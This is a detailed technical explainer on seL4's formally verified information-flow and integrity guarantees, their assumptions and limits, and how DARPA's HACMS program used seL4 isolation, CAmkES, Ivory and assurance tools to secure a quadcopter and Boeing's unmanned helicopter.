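Murray and colleagues compute the flow policy for the 2013 theorem from the access-control policy, so engineers don't draw its arrows themselves. The computation starts with what each partition can observe, which they call its extent. The extent contains the partition's own data, the data it may read, and anything the kernel reads during a system call and then reveals to it. The flow policy has an arrow from one partition to another if the access-control policy lets the first change anything in the second's extent.

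| Partition | What it can observe | Who can change that | Resulting arrows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera C | C's data | C | none from other partitions |
| Manager M | M's and C's data | M, C | C → M |
| Flight computer F | F's and M's data | F, M | M → F |

There is no arrow from C to F, so this is the intransitive policy the designers wanted. If an engineer mistakenly gives F the right to read x, F's extent then includes the camera's data, and the same rules add C → F. The theorem still holds for this system, but under the looser flow policy, and the extra arrow is the engineer's only sign of the mistake.

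Some of the kernel's mechanisms create information flows that an engineer might not expect. When two threads communicate through a synchronous endpoint, the sender waits until the receiver is ready and so learns something about the receiver. The rules therefore allow information to flow both ways. For a one-way channel, engineers have to use shared memory or asynchronous notifications, which never make the sender wait.

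The scheduler again counts as a partition with arrows to all the others and none from them.

### The information-flow theorem

The theorem is a version of noninterference based on von Oheimb's nonleakage, so it guarantees secrecy for the contents of other partitions but not for the fact that they ran. That fact is not secret on seL4, because the partitions run in a fixed order that all of them may know.

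To prove it, the developers reduced it to a condition on single steps, where a step is everything a partition does between two ticks of the kernel's timer. Let u be the partition running in state s, v any observer and S the scheduler. Let s′ and t′ be any states that can follow s and t after one step. The condition is:

> if s ~v t, and s ~S t, and (u → v implies s ~u t), then s′ ~v t′

When partition u takes a step, what partition v observes afterwards can depend only on what v and the scheduler could observe before the step and, if u may affect v, on what u could observe then. If u may not affect v, most of the proof follows from the integrity theorem, which shows that u's step leaves everything in v's extent unchanged. The case where u may affect v was harder. For example, when a partition sends a notification, the developers had to consider every state the receiving endpoint might be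 in and prove that the sender sees the same result each time.

Integrity carried over from the specification to the code without difficulty. Noninterference is guaranteed to carry over only if the specification leaves open no choices that a partition could see, because the code might make those choices based on a secret. The kernel did make some visible choices based on details of its memory that the abstract specification omitted.

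The developers therefore had to remove every choice of this kind from the specification. They replaced the open choices with placeholders, so that the same text could produce both a deterministic version for the confidentiality proof and the original version for proofs that didn't need the detail. Then they repaired the older proofs to match. A few open choices remain, such as how the kernel numbers address spaces internally, and the proof guarantees that the kernel never reveals them to programs.

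The main change to the C code was a new scheduler. The old one chose threads by priority across the whole system, which did not isolate partitions. The new one gives each partition fixed time slices in a fixed order and uses priorities only within a partition.

### Size and effort

The verified kernel had 8,830 lines of C in 2013, which the project usually rounds to 10,000. The proofs and specifications grew from about 200,000 lines in 2009 to 480,000 by 2014, and Heiser put them at well over a million in January 2025. The proofs also need maintenance, because the developers accept a change to the main kernel source only if the proofs still pass or someone updates them.

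| Proof | Finished | Effort reported at or near the time | Effort in the 2014 overview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional correctness | 2009 | about 25 person-years | 20 person-years |
| Integrity and authority confinement | 2011 | about 10 person-months | 7.4 person-months |
| Information flow | 2013 | about 51 person-months | 40.7 person-months |

On either set of figures, the security proofs took far less effort than the proof of functional correctness. The integrity proof took about 10,500 lines and the information-flow proof 27,756, not counting repairs to older proofs. Making the specification deterministic took almost half of the 51 person-months. Murray and colleagues still thought it worthwhile, because they estimated that a direct proof about the C code would have needed more than another 25 person-years.

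### How to set up a system so that the theorem applies

The information-flow theorem applies only to systems configured so that the access-control policy matches the capabilities the initial thread distributed and meets the conditions for every partition. This rules out an all-powerful manager like the one in the two-network device.

All interrupts except the timer's must be off, because seL4 doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. An interrupt is a signal a device sends to notify the processor of an event. Without these signals, device drivers must repeatedly check their devices for events.

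The proof requires that no partition can destroy a channel it shares with another. The kernel deletes an object when a program deletes the last capability to it, so a partition might learn from a deletion whether another partition still held a capability. Murray and colleagues report that some of the channels the proof uncovered surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years, and that nobody had explicitly considered this one. They prevent it by storing a spare copy of every shared capability where no partition can reach it, so that no partition ever deletes the last one.

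The proof also assumes that devices have no direct memory access, which would let a disk or network card write to memory without going through the processor's protection. It further assumes that partitions cannot communicate through a device outside the kernel's model.

Engineers can automate most of this setup. They describe the components and their connections in a framework such as CAmkES or the newer Microkit, which produces a detailed list of capabilities, and a program distributes those capabilities when the machine starts. By 2014 the developers had proved that this program, as designed, either produces exactly the listed configuration or halts, but had not proved the same of its C code. In January 2025 Heiser still described the proofs connecting the Microkit to the kernel as incomplete.

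### What the proofs assume

Klein (2009), the paper on the original proof, lists the assumptions that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware are correct. The 2013 proof kept these and added the configuration rules. The assembly code, which saves and restores registers among other things, has about 450 lines, and the boot code has about 1,200. Checking the machine code removes the need to assume that the compiler and the linker (the tool that joins compiled pieces into one program) are correct, but only on configurations where the developers have done that check. The seL4 Foundation, which coordinates the project, reports in *What the Proofs Assume* that people have thoroughly reviewed the remaining unproved parts by hand.

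Hardware can differ from its description in ordinary ways. Klein and colleagues had a development board that often delivered interrupts the kernel had disabled. This could not happen in their model, so going strictly by the proof, they could have deleted the code that handled these interrupts. They note that one can add the fault to the model, but somebody has to notice it first.

The project's record suggests that the remaining risk lies in the assumptions. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect since the developers completed the integrity proofs. In the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including its hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code. This is the project's own count, but it matches Regehr's results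 for CompCert, whose bugs were also outside the proved part. The fast route for short messages was unverified at first, and developers found a few defects in rare cases when they verified it.

### Covert channels

A covert storage channel is an unintended channel in which one partition leaves information in the machine's state and another reads it. On the Arm version of seL4, for example, all threads share a page of memory that holds information about whichever thread is running. The proof had to show that nothing from the previous partition remains there after a switch, and it covers registers, ordinary memory and the kernel's own data in the same way.

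The proof does not cover any processor registers that the kernel never reads and the formal model omits, so it holds even if the kernel fails to clear them. Engineers meet related difficulties when they move the kernel to new hardware. In a September talk about extending the security proofs to 64-bit Arm, Barry (2026) described the registers for floating-point arithmetic and for virtual machines, whose contents may stay in the processor when one thread replaces another. These registers needed new proof techniques.

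In a timing channel, one partition affects how long something takes and another measures it. The usual example is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If two partitions share a cache, one can push out the other's data, and the second can then infer something about the first from how long its own data takes to load. The proof doesn't cover such channels because the formal model contains no clock finer than the timer tick.

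The scheduler also had a timing channel. A partition could start a system call just before its time slice ended, and the kernel would not switch partitions until the call finished or reached a point where it could stop. Murray and colleagues list some remedies, such as refusing system calls near the end of a slice, emptying the caches at each switch, or dividing the caches among partitions. Each reduces performance somewhat, so they left the choice to whoever deploys the system. They thought that nobody could fully prevent timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the realistic aim was to reduce how much information gets through. In 2025 Heiser said that his group was working on preventing them, but still called the problem major and unsolved.

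Timing also matters for programs that need the processor promptly, such as those on a flight computer. Klein and colleagues computed an upper bound on how long the kernel could delay an interrupt. Their first analysis gave about a second. After they changed the kernel, the bound was 481 microseconds on their test board, where the longest delay they observed was 95 microseconds. An engineer cannot combine this bound with the information-flow theorem for devices that use interrupts, because the theorem requires those interrupts to be off.

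The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, made timing channels a practical way to steal data. Processors save time by carrying out instructions before it is clear whether they should run. If they should not have run, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, and an attacker can recover secrets by timing memory accesses. Because the processor still produces the results specified in its manual, it can satisfy the part of the hardware assumption that integrity needs while leaking confidential data.

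Trustworthy Systems separates these two parts of the assumption. All the proofs assume that the hardware behaves as the model describes. Only the confidentiality proof also assumes that the model includes every route by which information can travel, which the group acknowledges is false. The confidentiality theorem remains valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. The proofs therefore give much stronger assurance that a partition cannot change another's data than that it cannot learn it.

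### Which versions carry which proofs in 2026

Each seL4 proof applies only to a particular configuration, meaning a processor type and set of features. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the project's later announcement about 64-bit Arm.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | yes | yes | yes | yes |
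| 32-bit Arm with floating point | yes | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| 32-bit Arm running virtual machines | yes | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| 64-bit Arm running virtual machines | yes | yes | yes | not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | sources differ |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | not listed | not listed | not listed |

The 64-bit Arm (AArch64) row changed recently. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, an announcement on the project's forum, reports that the verification company Proofcraft has finished both the integrity and confidentiality proofs. *Verified Configurations* still describes integrity there as in progress, and Heiser (2026) expected the confidentiality proof by the middle of the year. For RISC-V, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* includes the machine-code check, but the Foundation's list of configurations does not.

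Proofs are also in progress for the versions with newer scheduling features, intended for systems that mix critical and less critical software. The developers have proved these versions functionally correct down to the design, but not yet down to the C code.

None of the listed configurations covers the boot code or the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach. A system whose devices write directly to memory therefore still has to trust them or their drivers. The Foundation also lists the multicore version of seL4 as unverified.

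## The case for isolation as the specification: the HACMS quadcopter and helicopter

seL4's developers argue that, for some systems, the kernel's isolation theorems are almost all the proof that security requires. This works if the architecture leaves an attacker no route to whatever needs protection. The kernel enforces the architecture while the system runs, so nobody has to verify the software inside most of the partitions. Usually a few small trusted components remain, which do need checking. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the developers illustrate the argument with the quadcopter's mission computer.

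### Four properties of a mission computer

In the program's second phase, the Air Team rebuilt the quadcopter's electronics to resemble the helicopter's. A flight computer read the sensors and controlled the motors, while a mission computer communicated with the ground station and ran the camera software. A CAN bus, the kind of internal network that cars have, connected the two computers. The mission computer also had an insecure WiFi link. The developers wanted it to have four properties:

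- Only correctly authenticated commands from the ground station reach the flight computer.
- Cryptographic keys do not leak.
- No other messages reach the flight computer.
- Untrusted payload software, such as the camera's, cannot influence how the aircraft flies.

They assumed an attacker might already control the camera, its drivers, the older payload software and everything that arrived from outside. They also assumed the cryptography was correct and that nobody could guess the keys. Jamming and attempts to overwhelm the radio link were out of scope.

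In their simplified design, the camera software, its drivers and the WiFi connection share one partition, L. It contains a virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a computer, running Linux. A diagram in the preprint of *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* labels this partition "untrusted" and "contained". The radio driver R, the crypto component K and the bus driver B each have a partition of their own. K holds the keys. It decrypts and checks what R receives, forwards authorised commands to B, and sends diagnostic data back to the ground. It also sends on the image-recognition results that it gets from L. The flow policy therefore needs these arrows:

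> R → K, K → R, L → K, K → B, B → K

There is no arrow from R or L to B, and no partition other than K has a capability to K's memory. The table shows how much of each property follows from these missing channels and how much depends on K.

| Property | What the architecture rules out | What K must still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only authenticated commands arrive | R and L sending anything directly to B | authenticate each command before forwarding it |
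| Keys do not leak | other partitions reading K's memory | never put a key in a message |
| No other messages arrive | any partition but K sending to B | send B nothing except authorised commands |
| Payload cannot influence flight | L affecting B except through K | never treat data from L as a command |

The argument requires no assumptions about Linux's millions of lines of code, but it depends on K behaving correctly, which the developers assume and do not prove. As with the manager in the earlier camera example, the system would still satisfy the flow policy if K mistook an image for a flight command and forwarded it.

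They count K as the only trusted component, because nothing else is connected to the bus driver. But a faulty driver could violate the third property by putting its own messages on the bus. Although an attacker would find it hard to corrupt the driver, which only K and the bus can reach, the argument still relies on its being correct.

The guarantee about keys is also weaker than the others. L and K run on the same computer and the confidentiality theorem does not cover timing channels, so a compromised Linux might learn something about a key through timing.

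### From the diagram to the running system

The argument is about a diagram with a few boxes, but a running system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. One wrong capability could allow a connection that the diagram does not show, so the developers generate the capabilities from the diagram.

They do this with CAmkES, in which an engineer joins components with three kinds of connector. A remote procedure call lets one component call a function in another, a dataport is memory that two components share, and an event is a signal that carries no data. Each component becomes a partition, and the engineer writes only the code inside it. CAmkES generates the "glue code" that passes messages between components. It also generates the initial thread's capability list, in a language called capDL.

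CAmkES also produces a proof that the capability list matches the diagram. The proof represents each as a graph of authority. For the capability list, it groups the kernel objects by component and uses the rules from seL4's integrity proof to work out what authority each group has over the others. For the diagram, it uses the authority that the connectors imply. The proof shows that both graphs have the same arrows between components, so anything an engineer concludes from the diagram about which components can affect which others also holds for the capability list. In 2018, the next link, the proof about the initial thread, still did not extend to the thread's code, but the developers point out that even this is more formal proof than the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, requires at its highest level.

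CAmkES can also prove that a remote procedure call to another component has the same effect as a local call. By 2018 the developers had completed this proof for only one type of connector. According to Rockwell Collins, the proof also assumes that the component at the other end runs valid glue code. It does not apply if that component is a Linux system under an attacker's control, as on the quadcopter's channel from L to K. In that case the receiver has to check that messages are well-formed.

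The Air Team modelled the aircraft in AADL, a language for describing the hardware and software of embedded systems, rather than writing the CAmkES description by hand. A set of tools called Trusted Build then generated the kernel configuration, the glue code and the final program from that model. Nobody proved Trusted Build correct, but Rockwell Collins considers its transformations simple enough that people can easily see that the result matches the model.

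A tool called Resolute checked the model itself, by looking for a justification for claims that engineers had written down. One claim was that a component receives only messages that have passed decryption. Paraphrased, its rule runs:

> x receives only decrypted messages if every connection into x either carries sensor data, or cannot be altered by others and comes from the decryption component or a component that itself receives only decrypted messages.

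Resolute works backwards from the motor controller, applying the rule at each connection. It accepted a simplified model of the quadcopter, but rejected a variant in which a safety controller could bypass decryption and send messages directly to the aircraft. The full model had seven times as many software components, and data could travel through them in loops, so Resolute would never have finished applying the simple rule. The team instead computed the set of components that a message could reach before decryption and checked that none of them had access to the motor controller.

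Resolute relies on the kernel's proofs but does not check them. In one example rule, it accepts that other programs cannot alter a program's memory if the model specifies seL4 as the operating system. The rule does not check whether the seL4 proofs cover the kernel version and configuration the team used.

### Ivory

The kernel separates partitions but does not protect a program from its own mistakes. For that, the security company Galois developed Ivory, a language for embedded software that compiles to a restricted form of C. An Ivory program cannot do arithmetic on pointers, use a null pointer or allocate memory dynamically. Each array has a fixed length, and the type of an array index records the largest value it can take. The compiler therefore rejects a program that could read past the end of an array, as well as a function that returns a pointer to memory released when the function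 returns.

Some faults depend on values known only when the program runs, so Ivory inserts checks for division by zero and for numbers too large for the space assigned to them. A companion language, Tower, describes the tasks in a system and the channels between them, and generates the code that connects them. Galois built Tower because engineers were still writing that code by hand in C and losing Ivory's guarantees.

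Memory safety was especially important on the quadcopter's flight computer because its processor had no hardware for keeping programs out of one another's memory. seL4 could not run without that hardware, so the team used a small operating system called eChronos, whose developers proved that it always runs the highest-priority task that is ready. That proof assumes that the application code behaves safely. The team wrote the flight software in Ivory to justify that assumption, so on this computer the language had to provide some of the separation that seL4 provided on the mission computer.

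Ivory does not guarantee that a program behaves correctly. A cryptographic component written in Ivory will not overflow a buffer, but it may accept a message that it should reject.

### The kernel that flew

Some of the theorems that the argument relies on did not cover the quadcopter's kernel. To host Linux, the mission computer used the 32-bit Arm version of seL4 that runs virtual machines. The developers had proved functional correctness for this version, but not integrity or confidentiality. It shares most of its design with the version that has those proofs, so it probably enforced integrity too.

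Devices that write directly to memory were another gap. The developers wrote a formal description of Arm's System MMU, which restricts the memory each device can reach, but left it out of the verification. Where a HACMS vehicle let Linux drive such a device, isolation depended partly on unverified code and hardware.

Isolation also does not guarantee that a partition gets processor time when it needs it. The developers calculated that the kernel could delay an interrupt by at most one millisecond in the HACMS configurations, but they had to use an older processor for the calculation because Arm no longer published the timing details of its newer ones. Rockwell Collins warns that the bound is not guaranteed for the processors on the aircraft.

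### Retrofitting the helicopter

The researchers could rebuild the quadcopter as they liked, but Boeing's helicopter already had mission software, which was one large program running on Linux. The developers wanted to add isolation to such a system in stages. John Launchbury, one of HACMS's managers, named the process "seismic security retrofit", after the practice of strengthening old buildings against earthquakes. Boeing's engineers did most of the work, using the researchers' tools. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a simplified version of the retrofit in four steps.

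The engineers began by moving all of the mission computer's software, including Linux, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, because an attacker who broke into the software still controlled everything in it. The move did let seL4 constrain the virtual machine monitor, the program that imitates hardware for Linux, so a fault in the monitor could crash its own Linux system but not the rest of the computer.

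Next they divided the software among several partitions. One virtual machine handled communication with the ground station and another handled navigation by camera. A small component running directly on seL4 gave both access to the network. The engineers had to decide which channels to allow between these partitions, and the developers consider it critical for security that each channel carries only what is necessary. Smaller partitions give stronger isolation, but they take more work to build and spend more time communicating.

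In the third step, the engineers replaced some of the virtual machines with programs that run directly on seL4, leaving the attacker much less code to exploit. They rewrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management software in Ivory. The camera and WiFi software stayed in a Linux virtual machine because rewriting it did not seem worth the effort.

Finally, they assessed the whole system by asking what an attacker could do from each partition. The networking component was ordinary C, much of it from existing libraries. An attacker who controlled it could alter or insert network packets but could not produce a valid command, because the traffic was encrypted. The developers expected the Linux partition to have vulnerabilities. The worst an attacker could do from there was send false data to the mission manager, which validated whatever it received from the camera.

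The developers' main claim for the method is that different levels of assurance can coexist in one system. Without isolation, a fault anywhere in the old mission software could affect all of it, so the system was only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part. After the retrofit, the engineers could keep a stock copy of Linux and concentrate on the few partitions between it and the flight computer. But the flight computer was safe from forged packets and false camera data only if the cryptography and validation in those partitions were correct, which Ivory does not guarantee.

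### The Red Team's tests

At the end of the first phase, the quadcopter had a faster processor and about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, including flight-control and communications software in Ivory. It dropped messages that were malformed or that it could not authenticate. The Red Team had six weeks, all the source code and design documents, and instructions to disrupt the aircraft by radio. Fisher and colleagues report that the team could not break in, and that a penetration-testing expert at DARPA called the quadcopter probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". seL4 was not yet part of the design, so this result is evidence for memory safety and authentication, not for isolation between partitions. The original aircraft had no security at all, so the improvement over the first assessment was bound to be large.

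The second phase tested isolation directly. Both aircraft now ran seL4 on their mission computers, with Linux in its own partition. Besides attacking by radio, the Red Team received root access to that partition, which let it run any code there. This simulated an attacker who had already broken into the legacy software, so the result did not depend on how hard the break-in would have been. After six weeks the testers had not broken in remotely, escaped from the Linux partition or disrupted either aircraft's operation. In one test they attacked the quadcopter from inside during flight and destroyed the vision application, but everything critical to flight continued to work.

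The helicopter also made a test flight with the new software, 18 months ahead of schedule. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

On 9 February 2017, the helicopter took off from Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew itself around nearby hills with a safety pilot on board, as the Federal Aviation Administration required. During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight, and the pilot never touched the controls. Fisher and colleagues report that the malware could not take the helicopter outside a set zone. By then the helicopter also had verified software that kept it inside that zone, so the result is evidence for isolation and the zone software together.

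In August 2021 DARPA took a quadcopter with HACMS software to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and invited attendees to break into it. DARPA reported that nobody succeeded. This is weaker evidence than the six-week assessments because the conference lasted only a few days, but it did expose the software to people with no connection to the program.

### What the Red Team still found

Draper Laboratory, which led the Red Team, gives a more mixed account of the final assessment. Its testers found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components. Freedom from each of these flaws is a general property, and the result is strong evidence that the researchers' tools secured all three. Draper also considers the vehicles more resistant to most attacks than nearly all hardened systems already in use.

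But the final vehicles still had critical vulnerabilities. Most of the worst flaws the Red Team had found in the original communications had counterparts in the new ones. Draper Laboratory does not blame the HACMS tools, since nobody had claimed that the tools could prove cryptographic protections secure.

This finding matters more to the mission-computer argument than that explanation suggests. The argument assumes correct cryptography, and the channel from the radio to the flight computer goes through the component that provides it. If an attacker can get that component to accept a false command, the kernel will deliver the command as designed. Draper Laboratory's summary does not break the flaws down by vehicle, so it is unclear whether the quadcopter's crypto component had one.

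The testers did find a flaw of this kind in an early version of the quadcopter's communication software. It allowed a replay attack, in which someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. Checks that a message is authentic and well-formed would accept the repeated message. A person found the flaw while preparing a formal model of the software. Draper Laboratory then showed that its automatic tools could find it too, both in a handwritten model and in one extracted automatically from the C code. Formal methods could detect the attack only once somebody had specified that the software must not accept the same message twice.

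Two other problems remained. Some specifications did not match what people wanted from the vehicles, as with the ground vehicle's braking. Some users of the tools, who were not experts in formal methods, believed they had stronger guarantees than the tools provided. The second problem weakens the case for the retrofit, because its great advantage is that ordinary engineers can carry it out.

One skilled team found no way to escape in six weeks, but a larger or more patient team might have. Apart from the simulated sabotage in the last phase, the tests stayed within the program's threat model of remote attacks. The program also changed the vehicles' processors, operating systems, programming languages and message formats together, so a comparison with the first assessment cannot show how much of the improvement came from isolation. The root-access tests come closest to showing the effect of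 isolation alone, because the attackers started inside Linux, past the defences that did not depend on the kernel.

### Limits that the developers acknowledge

No theorem covers the complete aircraft. The developers proved results about the kernel, about the match between the component diagram and the capability list, and about one kind of glue code. They argued only informally from these results that the payload cannot influence flight. In 2018 they thought a theorem for the whole system was clearly feasible but would require more work.

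The developers expect diminishing returns from the method if the architecture changes while the system runs, because the proof then applies to an outdated diagram. They expect the same if the property depends on many trusted components or on large ones. Engineers can study K by itself if only K must be correct, but if the bus driver and the mission manager matter too, someone must also show that all three work together correctly while running at the same time. The isolation theorems do not help with that.

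As a remedy, the developers suggested a library of reusable verified parts, including filters for data entering or leaving a partition and monitors for the running system. They hoped engineers could generate some of these parts from specifications, but someone would still have to decide what a filter should reject.

### CASE and PROVERS

DARPA's follow-on program, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), also started from an architecture model. A team led by Collins Aerospace, into which Rockwell Collins had merged, kept AADL, Resolute and seL4 and added tools that helped engineers change a model to meet a security requirement, for example by moving a risky component into its own partition or putting a filter in front of a vulnerable one. The tools could generate the filter's code from the engineer's specification.

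A later program, PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), aims to let software engineers without training in formal methods write software that is easier to verify, and to reduce the work of repairing proofs when the code changes.

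## The HACMS requirements that isolation could not supply

On both HACMS aircraft, commands from the ground had to pass through a few trusted components on the mission computer. seL4 kept other software from altering or bypassing those components, but its proofs don't specify which commands the components should accept. The Air Team had to get those rules from general security practice, a NATO standard, Boeing's wishes and the way a helicopter flies.

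### Genuine and well-formed messages

The quadcopter's radio protocol defined the types of message that the aircraft and ground station could exchange, but it had no way to check who sent them. In its final report, Rockwell Collins lists authentication as a strict requirement, meaning that the aircraft may act on a message only if it can establish beyond reasonable doubt that the ground station sent it. Secrecy was optional, because reading the commands would tell an attacker about the mission but would not let them fly the aircraft, as forging commands would.

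On the Red Team's advice, the Air Team chose a standard cryptographic method, AES-GCM, instead of inventing its own. AES-GCM encrypts a message and lets the receiver check that nobody without the key wrote or changed it, adding 16 bytes to each message. The helicopter used the same method, but Boeing's ground-station software did not support it, so the engineers put a small program between the station and its radio. That program authenticates whatever the station sends, so the team had to assume that the station was trustworthy.

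Authentication is a general property, but someone who knows the protocol has to define "well-formed" by listing the acceptable messages and the permitted values in each. On the helicopter, for example, a request for control had to contain a level of authority from 1 to 5 and a station number from 1 to 254.

The Air Team also built a filter for messages from untrusted devices on an aircraft's internal network. It demonstrated the filter with messages from a GPS receiver but did not include it in the final quadcopter. An engineer writes patterns that describe correct messages, and a tool called Guardol translates them into C code, a step supported by formal proofs. The patterns for the GPS receiver came from its manufacturer's data sheet. The team found that the data sheets for its hobbyist hardware often contained errors, and the filter would enforce any error copied into its patterns. It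 would also accept a false position in the correct format.

According to Fisher and colleagues, the Air Team proved that the quadcopter drops every unauthenticated or malformed message. An attacker therefore needs valid credentials, and even then can send only the small set of messages the aircraft expects.

This claim rested partly on an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence or smaller claims support each larger claim. Cofer and colleagues split the claim that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station into two parts, that the encryption is correct and that no command can reach the motors without passing through decryption. Resolute checked the second part by tracing connections in the architecture model.

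Resolute treats an engineer's rules as assumptions, so a bad rule can justify a false claim. Each rule describes one sufficient way to support a claim, and there may be others. If Resolute finds no support for "other programs cannot alter this memory", engineers therefore cannot conclude that other programs can alter it. That conclusion would need a separate claim with its own rules. Gacek, Backes and colleagues acknowledge in *Resolute* that assurance cases lack the rigour of formal proofs. The Air Team used an assurance case because some requirements are hard or impossible to state precisely, and because it can combine different kinds of evidence. Resolute's search covered the connections but not the cryptography.

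### Commands that have to arrive

An aircraft that ignored every message would never obey a forged one. It would also satisfy noninterference, since partitions that never communicate cannot affect one another. The Air Team therefore needed a liveness property, which guarantees that something desirable eventually happens. According to Fisher and colleagues, the team proved that the motor controller eventually acts on any authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter. An attacker can still jam the radio so that no message arrives. The team added software that detects attempts to flood the link, and someone has to choose its response for each mission.

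"Eventually" sets no deadline, so no test can refute the claim. However long a tester waits, the command might still take effect later.

The claim also depends on every link between the radio and the motors. One link was the CAN bus between the two computers, which carries at most eight bytes per message. Researchers from Data61 and Galois designed a protocol that splits longer messages and reassembles them. They checked a formal model of the protocol with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach, and added reasoning by hand because there were too many states to explore them all. They showed that the protocol never deadlocks and that every message sent arrives, provided the bus loses nothing.

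The protocol also had to deal with a known priority problem. A device could fill its sending buffer with unimportant messages, which had to wait while other devices sent moderately important ones. An urgent message stuck behind the unimportant ones could wait indefinitely. The researchers added a component that always sends the most urgent message next, cancelling a less urgent one in the buffer if necessary.

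Such models do not cover every fault in the real software. During the second phase, a communication driver on the quadcopter failed to clear an interrupt. The hardware kept raising it, tasks fell behind schedule and the aircraft eventually failed. The fault appeared only under the full software load, and the team fixed it two weeks before the demonstration, after at least a person-month of work. A driver can cause such a failure without reading or changing any other partition's data, so isolation would not have ruled it out.

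### Who may command the helicopter

The helicopter used a NATO standard called STANAG 4586, which is meant to let any compliant ground station control any compliant unmanned aircraft. The standard has five levels of interoperability, which determine what a station may do:

- **Level 1:** receive data from the payload, such as camera images, indirectly.
- **Level 2:** receive data directly from the aircraft.
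- **Level 3:** control and monitor the payload.
- **Level 4:** navigate the aircraft, except for launch and recovery.
- **Level 5:** navigate the aircraft, including launch and recovery.

Any number of stations may hold level 1 or 2, but at most one may hold level 3, and exactly one should hold level 4 or 5. The first security assessment found that, because the rules did not limit the number of stations at level 2, an attacker could add stations until the aircraft used all its bandwidth sending them data.

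The engineers put a new component, the LOI manager, between the authentication component and the programs that controlled flight and the camera. It tracks which station is in control and at what level, and forwards a message only if that level permits it. Most of its rules are a list of message numbers copied from the standard. For example, messages 800 to 999, which include navigation commands, require level 4 or 5.

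The other rules came from discussions with Boeing, whose system departed from the standard. As Rockwell Collins summarises the standard, a station can normally take control only if no other station is overriding control. Boeing let any station that met the level requirements override another, and the Air Team wrote its specification to match. The standard requires level 3 for camera commands, but Boeing's system also required the station to have selected the camera when it requested control before it sent those commands to the camera program. The standard does not state what level remains after a station gives up control. The team chose zero because that level had to permit nothing.

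A proof can show that a design follows whichever override rule the engineers wrote down, but not whether Boeing's rule is better than NATO's.

The team checked the design with AGREE, the Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment. Engineers give each component a contract listing what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. AGREE then checks whether the contracts together imply a requirement on the whole system. If they do not, it produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that violates the requirement. Someone still has to show, by model checking or testing, that each component's code meets its contract.

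AGREE proved that a navigation command reaches the flight program only if the current level is at least 4. It also proved that, when the current level is 3, a request for control takes effect within 200 milliseconds. Unlike the quadcopter's liveness claim, this one has a deadline, so a single slow run would refute it. The team could not prove two rules about switching between flight modes because its contract for the mode-switching component was incomplete. The LOI manager's contract also left out Boeing's list of which stations may hold which levels, and the team suggested leaving the correct lookup to the component's designer.

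One counterexample violated the rule that the helicopter may enter manual waypoint mode only while the level is 4 or 5. A station at level 4 sends the command, and the LOI manager forwards it. Before the flight program finishes processing the command, the station gives up control and the level drops to 0. The helicopter then enters the mode at level 0. The team concluded that the requirement was probably wrong and the design right. The station needs enough authority when it sends the command, whatever the level is when the mode changes.

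### Assumptions that the team knew were false

AGREE analyses a simplified model of the mission computer, and the team stated four of its simplifications openly.

The model assumes that a component produces output only when it has finished running. The team called this assumption "bad in general" because the real software can pass on an output earlier. The team accepted it here because each modelled component produces only one output per run.

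The model also assumes that components never interrupt one another, which the team called "actually false". The components had equal priority, and the kernel switched between them after fixed slices of time. But the requirements concerned delays of up to 200 milliseconds, and each component in the model ran for at most 50 microseconds. The team argued that if the proofs still held when each component took as long as all of them together, the real software should also meet the requirements.

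Another assumption is that components pack and unpack messages correctly. The real software flattens each message into an array before sending it. AGREE handles this badly, so the team assumed that the data was the same at both ends.

The last assumption, that messages never wait in a queue and each new message overwrites the old one, was also false, but AGREE had no good way to represent queues. This assumption caused a false alarm when another message overwrote an uploaded route in the model. The team thought the results still gave "some assurance".

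That is a weaker defence than the one for interruptions, because a false alarm only wastes time, whereas leaving real behaviour out of the model can leave faults undetected. For example, a command in the real system might wait in a queue while the station that sent it gives up control, and the analysis does not cover that case. Another simplification, letting components run at the same time, was harmless. A single processor cannot do this, so the proofs covered more behaviour than the aircraft could produce.

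### The geofence and the on-ground check

Boeing's engineers also added a geofence, software that keeps the helicopter inside a set zone. Rockwell Collins mentions civil uses, such as stopping stray hobby drones, and military ones, such as keeping aircraft out of no-fly zones and away from threats that appear during a mission. The helicopter's zone was a two-dimensional rectangle, which someone had to choose for the mission.

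The software enforced the helicopter's flight boundary in two ways. The mission computer rejected any route uploaded by the ground station that crossed the boundary. This was not enough, because two of the helicopter's modes do not follow a route. In one, the ground station directly supplies heading, speed and altitude. In the other, called slave-to-sensor, the helicopter circles whatever point its camera is looking at. The software also compared the helicopter's position and velocity with the boundary during flight, and if the helicopter was about to cross, made it loiter inside the zone.

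The two attacks in the final flight demonstration show why the helicopter needed both isolation and a geofence. In one, a virus from the maintenance device ran in the data recorder's partition and tried to fold away the camera. This attack worked on the old software, but the kernel confined it on the new software.

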